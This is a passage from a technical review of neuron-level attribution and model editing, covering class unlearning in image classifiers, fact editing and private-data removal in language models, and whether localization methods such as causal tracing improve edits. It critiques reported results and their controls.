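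A positive result can still mislead. In another version of the simulation, some shortcut motifs tended to occur together with real motifs whose units the network didn't use. With CRP scores, CUTTIE selected the units for those shortcut motifs because they carried information about the unused real motifs. The selection was statistically correct, but the shortcut motifs themselves had no effect on the correct answer.

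The researchers also applied CUTTIE, with CRP scores, to a trained network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 types of cell. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in five layers. Many of the patterns these units detect match known motifs, including ones for proteins active in the relevant cell types. The training data contained no labels for motifs, so the matches are good evidence that the units respond to biologically meaningful patterns. But there is no known correct set of units to check the selection against, and nobody ablated the selected units or edited their weights to see whether the network would lose the motifs.

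## Removing a class or concept from an image classifier

Chang, Zhu and colleagues counted how often each neuron was among the most relevant and used the resulting lists to delete whole classes from image classifiers. The edited networks are almost as accurate as networks retrained without the class. But the edit changes only one layer near the output, so the earlier layers still represent the class as they did before.

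### Disconnecting the most relevant neurons

The program ranks the neurons of one fully connected layer, then sets all the incoming weights of the top-ranked neurons to zero, without any further training.

Zeroing a neuron's incoming weights doesn't remove its bias. For every image, a ReLU neuron with a bias of 0.2 will then output 0.2, while one with a bias of −0.2 will output 0. Some disconnected neurons may therefore keep adding a constant to the class scores.

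The table compares the edited networks with networks retrained from scratch. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Removed class: edited | Removed class: retrained | Other classes: edited | Other classes: retrained | Editing time | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 0% | 97% | 97% | 0.68 s | 71 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 96% | 14.4 s | 484 s |
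| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0% | 82% | 82% | 0.53 s | 608 s |
| mini-ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 83% | 83% | 1.35 s | 2,866 s |

A simpler method, training the network on random labels for the unwanted class, did as well as the LRP edit on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but left accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes at 90%. It was also much slower.

How the neurons are disabled matters as well as which ones are chosen. When Chang, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the relevant neurons instead of disconnecting them, the CIFAR-10 network still recognized 95% of the images in the unwanted class, while accuracy on the other classes fell to 79%. Perhaps the noise reached every class through the neurons' outgoing weights.

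The figures for the other classes are averages, which can hide serious damage to one of them. If a CIFAR-100 network also lost a second class completely, its average accuracy over the 99 remaining classes would fall by only about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who deletes "zebra" should therefore check similar classes, such as "horse", separately.

### How many neurons the edit needs

Disconnecting the first few neurons on the list has almost no effect. These are the MNIST results for the epsilon rule, counting the 50 most relevant neurons on each image:

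| Neurons disconnected | Accuracy on the removed digit | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 98% |
| 4% | 99% | 98% |
| 8% | 64% | 97% |
| 12% | 13% | 96% |
| 16% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 97% |

Removing the top 20 of the layer's roughly 500 neurons caused no measurable harm, and the network stopped recognizing the digit only after about 80 were removed. Removing a class required removing about 25% of the layer for CIFAR-10 and about 10% for CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet.

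Chang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the slow initial drop in accuracy to redundancy, with the remaining neurons compensating for those removed. But accuracy can stay flat without any compensation, because a prediction changes only when another class scores higher than the correct one. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 0.1 to a digit's score of 10, and the nearest rival scores 4. Removing 20 neurons lowers the score to 8, but the prediction doesn't change until more than 60 are gone. Plotting the class score instead of accuracy would show whether the first 20 neurons removed contributed to it.

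The choice of LRP rule made little difference on MNIST. With 12% of neurons disconnected, the epsilon, gamma and both alpha-beta rules all left accuracy on the digit at 13%. With 8% disconnected, accuracy ranged from 56% to 64%. Such agreement is expected near the output, because all these rules rank a layer's positive contributors in the same order when the layer feeds the class score directly, as in the earlier worked example. The result therefore doesn't show that the rules would agree in layers farther from the output.

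PatternAttribution, a related method that uses patterns estimated from data as well as the network's weights, did much worse. With 20% of the layer removed, the network still recognized the digit 83% of the time. A variant of the method that treats positive and negative contributions separately reduced this to 0%.

#### Neurons shared between classes

Chang, Zhu and colleagues also made a list of neurons for each of ten classes in each dataset and counted how many neurons the lists shared. The largest overlap between any two lists was 43% on MNIST, 45% on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 47% on mini-ImageNet. No neuron was on all ten lists. They take this as evidence that each class has a distinct path through the network.

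Ten random lists would almost certainly have no neuron common to all of them either. On MNIST, each list contains 16% of the layer, so the expected number of neurons on all ten random lists is 500 × 0.16¹⁰, or about 0.000005. Two random lists would share about 13 neurons, but the most similar pair of digits shared 34. Some pairs of classes therefore rely on many of the same neurons, and the network can apparently lose those neurons when one class is removed and still recognize the other.

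#### Missing controls

The paper doesn't test random neurons from the same layer. This omission matters less here than in a test of general language ability, because removing random neurons would be unlikely to eliminate one chosen digit and leave the rest at 97%. A more useful control would be a ranking that takes less compute, such as activation times gradient. If that ranking produced the same results, they would owe little to LRP itself.

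The paper also doesn't say whether the accuracy test excluded the test images used to choose the neurons. Reusing them can hardly matter on MNIST, because the test set has over a thousand images of the digit 1 and the method used 36. But CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so reusing a few dozen could make the edit look more effective than it is.

### What the edited network still contains

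Chang, Zhu and colleagues avoid editing the output layer because, they say, this would only suppress the class's output instead of unlearning the class. The same objection applies to editing the layer just before it. Because that edit leaves the activations of every earlier layer unchanged, a probe trained on any of those layers would recognize the class just as well as in the original network.

The paper's heatmaps fit this explanation. After the edit, more pixels of the removed digit count against the prediction, but Chang, Zhu and colleagues note that the network "still extracts the main information from the image". On CIFAR-100, the heatmaps barely change. The researchers interpret the changes as evidence that the edit broke the original path to the class. A broken path near the output would produce the same heatmaps whether or not the earlier layers had lost anything.

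They also tried a membership inference attack, which uses a separate classifier to identify the removed class's training examples. The attack missed at least 99% of them in all four edited networks. But it uses only each network's output probabilities, so it can't detect information that remains in hidden layers.

The paper's theoretical argument has a similar gap. The paper assumes that neurons with high relevance store key information about a class, then uses a Taylor expansion to argue that changing them will change the output. The expansion can show at most that the output depends on those neurons. It also assumes small changes in activation, but the edit switches the neurons off.

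### Perfect scores without any unlearning

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) includes a comparison with logit masking that shows these accuracy figures are weak evidence that a class has been removed. Logit masking sets the unwanted class's score to minus infinity so that the network never chooses it, but leaves all the weights unchanged. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs with one class removed.

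| Network | Other classes | Removed class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.80% | 75.60% |
| Retrained without the class | 85.96% | 0% |
| Logit masking | 86.82% | 0% |
| Random relabelling | 86.32% | 0% |

Logit masking scores slightly better than retraining, even though it removes no information from the network. Accuracy on the other classes rises because the network can no longer misclassify their images as the masked class. Chang, Zhu and colleagues report 0% accuracy on the removed class and normal accuracy on the others, but a network could produce the same result without having lost any information.

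Lowering one bias in the output layer can have much the same effect. When Hatami and colleagues lowered the bias for the frog class by 5.5 in a five-layer network, accuracy on frogs fell to about 19%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 90%. They found that several unlearning methods also lower this bias strongly. But a low bias alone doesn't prove that a method is superficial, since retraining without the class lowers it too.

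#### Measuring forgetting inside the network

To look beyond the output, Hatami and colleagues defined a selectivity score for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{Selectivity}_\ell = \big(\mathrm{AUC}_\ell^{\text{original}} - \mathrm{AUC}_\ell^{\text{edited}}\big) - \big(\mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{original}} - \mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{edited}}\big)$$

AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random image of the removed class higher than a random image of another class, so 0.5 is chance level. Acc is a probe's accuracy at telling the remaining classes apart. If an edit lowers AUC from 0.99 to 0.79 and Acc from 90% to 88%, selectivity is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points.

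Logit masking changes no hidden layers, so its selectivity is exactly zero in all of them. The LRP edit also has zero selectivity in every layer before the one it changes. Hatami and colleagues didn't test the LRP edit, but they found weak, near-zero or negative selectivity for existing methods when they removed cats and dogs from the five-layer network. A negative score means the edit damaged the remaining classes more than it hid the removed one.

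Interpreting the score requires comparison with a network retrained without the class, because a probe can often recognize a class that the network never saw. The score also combines removal of the class with changes in accuracy on the remaining classes, so an edit that removes nothing and improves accuracy on the others by three points gets a selectivity of 3.

Another problem is that removing a second class can restore a network's ability to recognize the first. Hatami and colleagues removed airplanes and then automobiles from a CIFAR-10 network using SalUn, a method that trains on random labels but updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Accuracy on airplanes was 0% after the first edit. After the second, accuracy was 0% on automobiles but 45.7% on the two classes together, so the network again recognized about 91% of airplanes. The first edit may have only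 hidden the class, or the second round of training may have included airplane images, but it is unclear from the paper which.

#### Choosing different weights

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether SalUn's choice of weights helps it remove more of a class. They compared training only the weights SalUn selects with training an equally large random selection and training without restriction, keeping everything else the same.

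All three versions left the class equally recoverable from ResNet-18's hidden activations. On CIFAR-10, matching images to a class's average activations identified the removed class about 52 percentage points more often than in a retrained network. On CIFAR-100, all three left the classes about as recoverable as retraining did, but retraining did little to prevent recovery.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the similarity to where the gradient is concentrated. Before any weights were selected, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 was already in the last layers, so every version mainly changed those layers. SalUn also selected largely the same weights for different classes. When the researchers froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the earlier layers, the network still stopped predicting the class, but a linear probe could separate that class from the others.

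These results show that a network can stop predicting a class under several different choices of which weights to change, while keeping the information that distinguishes that class. They don't show that neurons ranked by LRP are no better than randomly chosen ones, because SalUn ranks weights by their gradients.

### Removing a direction instead of neurons

If several classes share the same neurons, no list of neurons can separate them cleanly. Hatami and colleagues' method, DAMP, removes a direction in a layer's activations, which can involve many neurons.

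Suppose a layer has two neurons with average activations of (1, 1) on horses and (3, 1) on zebras. The next layer contains a unit with weights (2, 0), so it computes 2 for the average horse and 6 for the average zebra. Deleting the first neuron would reduce both outputs to 0, which damages the recognition of horses as well as zebras.

DAMP first finds the part of the zebra average that no combination of the other classes' averages can reproduce. Twice the horse average is (2, 2), the closest match to (3, 1), and the remainder is (1, −1). Dividing this by its length gives a direction $q$. DAMP then removes the next layer's sensitivity to that direction:

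$$W' = W\big(I - \alpha\, q q^\top\big)$$

Here $W$ contains the next layer's weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, the unit's weights change from (2, 0) to (1, 1). It still computes 2 for the average horse, but now computes 4 for the average zebra. It would also compute 4 for an input equal to twice the average horse.

The edit applies at five stages of the network, with its strength depending on the accuracy $a_\ell$ of a probe that separates the unwanted class from the rest:

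$$\alpha_\ell = \min\{1, \max(0,\, 2a_\ell - 1)\}\cdot \frac{\ell}{5}$$

A probe accuracy of 90% gives a strength of 0.8 at the last stage but only 0.16 at the first. The early layers change little because they detect edges and textures that most classes share.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DAMP reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0% and left accuracy on the other classes at 86.20%, close to the retrained network's 85.96%. It also came closer than earlier methods to the retrained network's selectivity. It did badly when Hatami and colleagues removed 5% of the Tiny-ImageNet classes from the five-layer network. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 34.68%, compared with 54.69% after retraining.

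The formula for $\alpha$ also wasn't always enough. For an image transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, Hatami and colleagues added 3 to every $\alpha$. The edit multiplies the weights' response to direction $q$ by $1 - \alpha$, which then lies between −3 and −2, so the next layer receives the zebra signal reversed in sign and at least twice as strong. This can stop the network from predicting the class, but it doesn't remove the signal.

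Even with $\alpha = 1$, DAMP removes only the difference between class averages. Zebras could still differ from horses in how their activations vary around the average, and a more flexible probe might detect this. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes classes are mostly separable by a linear boundary and well described by their averages.

### Correcting a misleading concept

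Correcting a network that relies on a misleading cue is easier in one respect than deleting a concept, because the network may still detect the cue. In the watermark case that Achtibat and colleagues found with concept relevance propagation, watermarks only have to stop affecting the network's decision about safes. An edit too superficial for a deletion request can therefore be a complete correction.

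The main difficulty is that the watermark channel also detected pumas' whiskers. Suppose such a channel has an activation of 2 on both watermarks and whiskers, and its weight is 1.5 for the "safe" score and 1 for the "puma" score. Deleting the channel lowers a watermarked safe's "safe" score by 3, but also lowers a puma's "puma" score by 2. Zeroing only the "safe" weight also removes the 3 points from the "safe" score, but leaves the "puma" score unchanged.

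This works only if the channel feeds the class scores directly. A channel in an earlier layer has no separate weight for each class, because later layers mix its output with that of other channels. One option would be to find a direction for the watermark by comparing activations on the same photos with and without it, then remove that direction as DAMP does for a class. But if watermarks and whiskers activate the layer in exactly the same way, no direction separates them, and any edit at that layer will affect both.

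A successful correction can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test photos. Suppose 20% of the photos of safes have a watermark, and the network recognizes all of those but only 80% of the rest. Its accuracy on safes is 84%. If the correction makes it recognize watermarked safes no better than the others, its accuracy falls to 80%. A fairer test is to add the watermark to photos of safes and other objects and check whether the predictions change.

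## Editing facts and removing memorized text in language models

An image classifier has one output per class, so it is clear which score an edit should lower. A language model has no such output for a single fact, because it can express the fact in many wordings and the words of the answer also appear in unrelated sentences. Researchers still score the model's parts, select some, change them and measure the result, but a good edit has to work for every wording of the fact without affecting other uses of the same words.

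### Knowledge neurons and privacy neurons

Dai and colleagues tried several edits on BERT after using IG to list a few neurons for each fact. They suppressed a fact by setting its neurons' activations to zero, and amplified it by doubling them. To replace a fact, they changed the value vector $v_i$ of each listed neuron:

$$v_i' = v_i - \lambda_1 e_\text{old} + \lambda_2 e_\text{new}$$

Here $e_\text{old}$ and $e_\text{new}$ are the model's vectors for the old and new answers, and the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the edit. To erase a whole relation, such as everyone's place of birth, they collected the neurons that recurred across its facts and set their value vectors to zero.

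Suppose someone wants the model to name Cork as Ireland's capital, and a listed neuron has an activation of 2. If the vectors for "Dublin" and "Cork" have length 1 and are at right angles, and both strengths are 1, the edit lowers the score of "Dublin" by 2 and raises that of "Cork" by 2, ignoring later layers. It has the same effect on every other prompt that activates the neuron this strongly, which could include a question about Ireland's largest city, where the correct answer is still Dublin. Facts of the same type also share neurons, so the edit could affect prompts about other capitals too. In tests cited by Niu and colleagues, knowledge-neuron edits often failed even on the fact they targeted.

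*DEPN* (Wu et al., 2023) adapts the approach to privacy. It uses IG to find "privacy neurons", which contribute most to the model's output of private information, and sets their activations to zero. This requires having the private text already, because IG needs a specific output to attribute to neurons. Setting an activation to zero on every input has the same effect as deleting the neuron's value vector, so the model also loses whatever else the neuron contributed.

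Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* that methods like DEPN miss how information flows between layers because they score neurons one at a time. They add that pruning neurons based only on their importance to the forget set can break computations the model needs for the retain set.

### Subtracting relevance on ordinary text

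One way to protect the rest of the model is to compare a neuron's score on unwanted text with its score on ordinary text. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) did this with LRP on OPT, a language model that Meta released in 2022. They aimed to reduce its toxic replies and repetitive text without further training.

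For toxicity, they collected 93 prompts whose replies scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to an automatic rating service. For repetition, they used 53 prompts that reliably made the model repeat itself. The ordinary text was 128 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages. They averaged each part's relevance over the examples in each set and subtracted:

$$R^\text{diff} = R^\text{general} - R^\text{unwanted}$$

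They then pruned the parts with the lowest differences. For toxicity, they removed 100 feed-forward neurons, about 0.3% of the total, and for repetition, about 7,000 single weights, or 0.03% of the weights leading into feed-forward neurons. LRP scores a single weight by the share of relevance it carries from one neuron to another.

Pruning the 100 neurons lowered average toxicity and, in the best case, left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged. Pruning the weights made replies less repetitive, with little effect on perplexity. Hatefi and colleagues present the main results as plots, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to state. The effect varied between prompts. Pruning much less barely changed the behaviour, while pruning much more damaged the model's general performance.

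The toxicity result is limited because Hatefi and colleagues measured the changes for individual prompts on the same 93 prompts they used to choose the neurons. All of those prompts began with a score of at least 0.9, so toxicity had almost no room to rise, and nearly any edit that changed the replies would have lowered the average. A test on new prompts would show whether the edit works more widely, and a layer-matched control would show how much of the drop would happen whichever neurons were pruned.

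The comparison with other rankings partly answers this objection. LRP reduced both behaviours more reliably than the plain gradient or Wanda. For a single weight $w$, the difference between two Wanda scores is

$$|w|\,\big(\|X^\text{general}\| - \|X^\text{unwanted}\|\big)$$

where $\|X\|$ is the overall size of the weight's input on each set. This selects weights whose inputs are larger on toxic text, whether or not the output depends on them. An LRP score also depends on the later layers, which may explain its advantage.

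#### What subtraction selects

Subtraction doesn't always protect the neurons that ordinary text needs most. The table gives made-up relevance scores for three neurons.

| Neuron | Ordinary text | Toxic text | Difference | Toxic divided by ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | −4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the scores means pruning neuron 1 first, although the model relies on it more than on the other two for ordinary text. Dividing the scores puts neuron 2 first, which is probably the better choice. MANU, an earlier method that Li and colleagues use for comparison, also divides scores, but it bases them on neurons' activations instead of their relevance.

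The difference also depends on the size of the output, because a higher output score on toxic text gives every neuron more relevance there. If all the toxic scores in the table doubled, neuron 3 would have a difference of −3 and become a candidate for pruning, even though its share of the total hadn't changed. Dividing each score by the total relevance before subtracting would correct for this, but averaging over examples doesn't.

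LRP also seems to need many examples. Hatefi and colleagues tested this with ordinary pruning of TinyLlama, a small language model, removing the lowest-scoring half of the weights in each row. With 128 long samples, LRP gave a perplexity of 11.85, worse than Wanda's 11.52. With 8,192 samples, LRP improved to 11.35. Its results were unstable when the sample set was small. The toxicity and repetition sets had only 93 and 53 prompts, so different prompts might have produced a noticeably different list.

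In Llama-3-8B, the same row-by-row pruning raised perplexity from 6.13 to 9.82 with LRP and 9.86 with Wanda. Eswar and colleagues tested a closely related model, but removed whole rows and compared them across layers. Wanda did far worse than LRP in those tests, and both did much more damage than in Llama-3-8B despite removing a smaller share. This suggests that what to remove and which parts to compare with each other can matter more than which score to use.

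### Scoring neurons across layers

Li and colleagues' MIP-Editor addresses the other objection to DEPN by scoring neurons in several layers together. It is for models that accept images as well as text. Such a model may reveal a person's details when given either a name or a photo, so an edit that prevents this for one may not prevent it for the other.

Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on profiles of people and then tried to remove some of the profiles. Their main benchmark contains profiles of 500 invented people and 153 celebrities. The models had therefore learned much of the information shortly before the edit, and they may not have stored it the way they store facts from their original training.

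#### The path score

A path is a set of neurons chosen from successive feed-forward layers. To score one for text, MIP-Editor scales all its neurons together from zero to their actual activations $\bar w_1, \dots, \bar w_N$ in $m$ steps. With $F$ for the probability of the correct answer, the printed formula is

$$\mathrm{IGI} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar w_j \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_l}\Big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w_1, \dots, \tfrac{k}{m}\bar w_N\Big)$$

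Scaling several layers together can reveal redundant neurons in different layers, which IG misses when it scales one layer at a time.

The formula is also flawed because it multiplies each neuron's activation by the sum of all the gradients on the path, whereas ordinary IG multiplies it by only that neuron's own gradient. Suppose the path already contains a neuron with an activation of 1 and a constant gradient of 1. Adding a neuron with the same values gives a score of (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4 per step. Adding a neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0 gives (1 + 4) × (1 + 0) = 5, so the path scores higher with a neuron that has no effect on the answer. As printed, the formula partly rewards large activations, though the program may compute something different.

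For the image layers, MIP-Editor squares the gradients of the answer's log-probability. This discards their sign, so a neuron that lowers the probability of the correct answer counts as much as one that raises it.

Because trying every possible path would take far too long, the search starts at the lowest layer, tries each neuron there, keeps the best one and moves up a layer. It never revisits a choice, so it can miss two neurons that matter only in combination. It also requires a lot of computation, because every candidate neuron needs its own set of gradient calculations.

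#### The edit

MIP-Editor first sets the activations of the selected neurons to zero. It then retrains only those neurons, with a method called representation misdirection. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's hidden state at one layer for input $x$, and $h'(x)$ the edited model's. For an example $x_f$ from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set, training minimizes

$$\big\|h'(x_f) - \lambda \|h(x_f)\|\, u\big\|^2 + \gamma\, \big\|h'(x_r) - h(x_r)\big\|^2$$

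where $u$ is a random direction and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are strengths. The first term pushes the hidden states for unwanted examples in the random direction, and the second keeps the others where they were. The pruned neurons thus return to use with new weights, which makes this a targeted form of retraining rather than a deletion.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B when the forget set is 5% of the data. It includes versions of the method that omit or replace a part.

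| Version | Image questions: forget | Image questions: retain | Text questions: forget | Text questions: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 39.20% | 37.72% | 49.60% | 47.20% |
| Full method | 4.80% | 58.19% | 9.26% | 36.31% |
| Simpler activation score selects the neurons | 2.40% | 2.11% | 2.40% | 2.15% |
| Misdirection on the whole model | 8.00% | 14.65% | 12.00% | 10.99% |
| Pruning without misdirection | 43.60% | 46.00% | 42.80% | 52.08% |
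| Ordinary fine-tuning instead of misdirection | 46.40% | 42.23% | 34.40% | 31.62% |
| Text neurons only | 36.00% | 31.60% | 41.60% | 45.99% |
| Image neurons only | 32.00% | 33.46% | 49.60% | 47.55% |

The path score appears to protect the retain set, where accuracy on image questions is 58.19% with it and 2.11% without it. It doesn't improve forgetting, since a simpler score leaves even lower accuracy on the forget set, as does almost any change that breaks the model. Misdirection causes most of the forgetting. Pruning alone leaves accuracy on the unwanted image questions slightly higher than before the edit, so removing the selected neurons doesn't remove the information.

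The 56-point difference on the retain set probably overstates the value of the path score. The model edited using the simpler score no longer works, with about 2% accuracy on everything, but a gentler edit to the same neurons might have kept it working. The comparison also lacks random neurons from the same layers, so it is unclear whether the path score finds especially suitable neurons or the simpler score finds especially harmful ones.

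Another result is hard to explain by where the answers are stored. Editing only the text neurons lowers accuracy on the unwanted text questions to 41.60%, but editing both the text and image neurons lowers it to 9.26%. A question without an image should not pass through the image layers, and editing only the image neurons leaves accuracy at 49.60%. Since the image neurons can't hold these answers, the extra drop must come from the training, perhaps because training both sets of neurons changes the text neurons differently than training them alone.

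Accuracy on the retained image questions rose by about 20 points, which Li and colleagues describe as improved retention. The increase is probably new learning, because the edit trains on the retain set and retention alone can't raise accuracy above its original level. The increase could also hide the loss of other abilities that the retain set doesn't cover.

The method worked less well in other tests. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the unwanted image questions only from 56.80% to 38.40%. With a forget set of 10% of the data, it lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on the unwanted text questions from 54.80% to 36.40%, a much smaller drop than with 5%.

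#### Are the paths specific?

Li and colleagues also compared paths with separately scored neurons by keeping the top neurons in each layer and zeroing the rest. The model's answers were best with about 512 neurons per layer chosen by paths, and came close to that quality with about 8,000 per layer when neurons were scored separately. They conclude that paths capture more of what the model needs.

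But the model relied on these neurons to answer questions from both the retain set and the forget set. They are therefore useful to keep in a smaller model but risky to edit for unlearning, which should ideally target neurons that matter only to the forget set. This overlap may also explain why the edit has to retrain the neurons after pruning them.

In a further test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the edited model's outputs whether a question was about the unwanted information. On the main benchmark, it was right more than 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for models edited with most earlier methods. They count this as a success because the model responds differently to questions about the unwanted information than to other questions. This could be a problem for privacy requests, because an outsider who can recognize questions about deleted people can work out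 whose data was removed. The edited model also generates made-up replacements for the removed information. In one example, it described a person whose main activity was attending school as someone who enjoys painting.

### Choosing words instead of neurons

IG can also guide unlearning without selecting any neurons. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose which words to hide in the text that a model should forget. The current version of the paper tests three language models with about 7 billion parameters each.

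The models had learned about 200 invented authors. To remove an author, the program asks the model many questions about that person and records its answers. IG then divides the log-probability of each answer among the answer's own tokens, and the program adds up the scores of tokens that belong to the same word. If $s_i(w)$ is the score of word $w$ in answer $i$, its total for the author is

$$S(w) = \sum_i \frac{\max(s_i(w), 0)}{\sum_u \max(s_i(u), 0)}$$

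where $u$ runs over all the words in the answer. Dividing by the answer's total stops a single long answer from dominating. The program replaces the five highest-ranked words with a mask marker, along with the author's name, and trains the model to produce these masked answers. It mixes in normal answers about other authors to preserve them.

Removing two authors from Llama-2-7B cut the share of answers that named them from 100% to 0%, and from 95% to 0% when the questions were reworded. For other authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones barely fell, from 0.826 to 0.820, where 1 is a perfect match.

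Chang, Zhu and colleagues then replaced IG with other ways of choosing words. They tried picking words at random, using software that recognizes names, places and similar terms, and prompting the model itself to mark sensitive words. They trained each version until it almost never named the authors. The table shows the overlap for answers about the other authors.

| Model | IG | Random words | Recognized names and terms | Words marked by the model |
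|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.812 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.538 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.527 | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.545 |

IG does about as well as random selection, and slightly worse in Qwen2.5-7B. Its masks cover slightly more of the correct answer's words than random selection does in Llama-2-7B (19.8% against 19.1%) and Qwen2.5-7B (19.2% against 16.8%), and the same share in Vicuna-7B.

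This comparison can't reveal much, however, because the part of the method that IG controls has little influence on the result. Between 71% and 77% of the words that IG selected were also in the random selection, so the training texts were similar from the start. Every version also masks the author's name, and the test of forgetting measures only whether that name appears.

The test also gives little evidence of whether the model forgot the facts, because the masks cover only about a fifth of the words in the correct answers. Much of the content can remain in the text that the model learns to produce. In one example, the masked answer omits the author's name but still describes his novels as promoting tolerance and empathy. A model could pass by describing an author's life in detail without giving the name.

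The IG scores may be inaccurate. With the 32 steps that Chang, Zhu and colleagues used, the scores' total differed from the change in the answer's log-probability by 81.2, and with 128 steps the difference was 34.2. More accurate scores might improve the choice of words, but the test would need to check for facts as well as names to detect the improvement.

The training adds small adjustable matrices to the query and value matrices of the attention layers and freezes everything else, including the feed-forward weights, where Dai and colleagues looked for facts. The model still stops naming the authors, so a model can pass this test without a change to any knowledge neuron.

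## Whether better localization makes better edits

Training only a language model's attention layers was enough to stop it from naming an author, although most researchers look for facts in the feed-forward layers. If an edit can work away from where a fact is supposed to be, locating the fact may not be worth the effort. Several studies have compared edits at a fact's location with edits elsewhere, and their results seem to conflict.

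### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

ROME, the editing method that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, changes one feed-forward layer. Its designers chose the layer by causal tracing. The model first completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally. It then completes the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher copies the outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the normal run into the noisy one and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

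$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_\text{restored} - p_\text{noisy}}{p_\text{normal} - p_\text{noisy}}$$

If copying some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their effect would be 0.5. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, a choice based on averages over many facts. But tracing places many individual facts in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit works better in the layers where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each correct answer with a false one, trying nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing. Within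 layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

These percentages are less decisive than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain.

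A follow-up with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, is more informative because the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for causal tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task that closely imitates causal tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the correct answer to a noisy prompt.

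The experiments didn't include LRP or IG, and they compared layers, not neurons within a layer. They are still relevant to both methods. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting representations to zero, and the one-neuron version of IG also measures the effect of setting a value to zero. Tracing, ablation, LRP and IG all describe how the current output depends on the current activations, but someone planning an edit needs to know how the output will respond to new weights. LRP or IG might predict this better than tracing does, but showing that would require the same kind of test, in which each fact is edited in several places.

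The result also weakens a common argument for localization. Dai and colleagues, like many others, supported their choice of neurons by changing those neurons and observing the expected change in the output. If the same change works almost anywhere in the network, its success at the chosen neurons is poor evidence that the information is stored there.

### Random weights as a rival

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They used two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, of which they tried to remove 10%. Three localization methods ranked the feed-forward value vectors. The researchers then trained only the top 10% of vectors with negative preference optimization (NPO), which minimizes

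$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_\text{original}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is an unwanted answer to question $x$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls the strength. Training lowers the probability of the answer relative to the original model, and the gradient shrinks once the answer is unlikely.

Stronger unlearning usually does more damage to other knowledge, so comparing two methods at one arbitrary strength can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotted retention against forgetting, and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

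| Vectors trained | LLaMA3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random vectors did best in both models. In two follow-up tests, one with fewer vectors and one with a different unlearning method, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection (0.526 against 0.521, and 0.498 against 0.493). But in both tests, the model had forgotten less with WAGLE than with random selection by the time its general performance had fallen by 5%.

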